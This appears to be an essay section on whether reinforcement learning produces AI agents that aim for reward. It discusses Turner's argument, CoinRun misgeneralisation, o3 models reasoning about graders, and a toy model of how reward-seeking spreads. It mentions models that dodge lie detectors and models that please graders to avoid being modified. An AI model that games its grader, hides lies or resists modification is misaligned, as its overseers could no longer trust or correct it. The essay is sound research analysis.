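In a 2022 essay, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the "optimization target" of a trained agent. In a policy-gradient update, the reward is a number that determines how strongly training reinforces whatever led to an action. The agent may never observe that number. An agent rewarded for reaching coins therefore comes to do more of what it was doing before it reached them, which may or may not include thinking about reward. An agent that knows it could tamper with its reward counter has a reason to do so only if training has already given it an aim that tampering would serve. A designer therefore can't infer that a trained agent aims for reward just because the best policy would maximise it.

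CoinRun fits this argument well. The agent ran past the coin, which was its only source of reward, and then past the place where its critic predicted the most reward. Højmark and colleagues also accept the core of the argument, writing that a model can consistently earn high reward without any internal representation of reward.

The most serious objection is that enough training on enough tasks should produce a policy that works out what earns reward and then does it. Training keeps changing the policy until it scores well, and a policy of this kind will score well in every environment, including those where habits fail.

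Turner answers that training can reinforce only what the agent already does or thinks. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) supports this premise with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency is proportional to the trait's covariance with fitness, and the paper substitutes reward for fitness. In its simulations, traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer, as the equation predicts. A trait that no output displayed couldn't spread, however highly it would have been rewarded.

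This answer to the objection works better for a game-playing agent than for a language model. The CoinRun agent had no concept of reward to reinforce, whereas language models have read about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. The o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in about 30% of transcripts on tests designed to draw out such reasoning. If that reasoning leads to higher scores, the training update strengthens it. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) states the general idea that a well-rewarded behaviour reinforces the motive behind it at the expense of other motives.

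Another objection is that some agents choose actions by predicting reward. A program that searches through possible futures and picks the one with the highest predicted return aims for reward, or for its estimate of reward, because its designers built it to. Turner's argument is strongest for agents that learn a policy directly and weaker for these planners.

The o3 results refute a strong reading of Turner, that reinforcement learning won't produce models that aim for reward. They are compatible with the mechanism Turner describes, in which reward reinforces whatever came before it, including thoughts about the grader. They don't test Turner's narrower claim that agents won't come to value reward mainly as an end in itself, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only for some further purpose, such as keeping developers from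 modifying it.

### What more varied training can repair

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it at test time, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and it learned to collect coins placed anywhere. An agent that only runs right will sometimes miss the coin on such levels, so it earns less reward than one that seeks the coin.

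Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then widened the region around the corner where it could appear. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location had already become unreliable. A designer therefore can't assume that a few unusual levels will be enough to teach the intended aim.

The designer also has to know which features to vary. The coin was always at the end of the level, which is easy to notice afterwards, but a realistic task has many such coincidences, and nobody can list them all. *CoinRun* (2023) tries a different fix, in which the agent keeps learning on levels with the coin in new places but gets no reward information there. It reports that this agent pursued the correct goal. The designer doesn't have to score the new levels, but the agent still needs access to them.

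Varying the training environments cannot distinguish between two aims that earn the same reward in every case the trainer can measure. If a trainer tempted a model to lie in a thousand different settings and penalised every lie the detector caught, a model that aimed only to avoid getting caught would lose no reward. Each new environment also has its own grader. A model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards, and acts accordingly, scores at least as well as one that follows the developers' intentions, and better wherever the grader makes a mistake.

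Variety may even make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare reward-seeking reasoning with behaviours that earn high reward without any thought of reward. In a simplified version of this comparison, each environment has a habit of its own that earns full reward and starts with a probability of 10%. Aiming for reward earns full reward everywhere but starts at 0.1%. A habit gets a push only when training uses its environment, while aiming for reward gets one every time. With K equally common environments, the average pushes at the start are proportional to

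each habit: 0.1 / K

aiming for reward: 0.001

so aiming for reward grows faster once there are more than 100 environments. If it starts out ten times as rare, it needs ten times as many. *Physics of RL* similarly reports that enough diversity can make up for a low starting probability, with a boundary that is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

By the same arithmetic, training favours any aim that works everywhere, including the aim of doing what the developers intend. Variety can thus replace a narrow habit like running right with a more general aim, but it doesn't determine whether that aim is to do what the developers intend or what the grader rewards. That depends on which aim is more common at the start and on how often the grader rewards something the developers didn't want.

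Researchers have begun to measure these pressures in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Developers can use it to find what is spreading a misaligned trait and address the cause. If the cause is a grader that misses certain lies, adding environments with the same grader won't help, but a better detector will, because the two aims then earn different rewards on every lie it newly catches.
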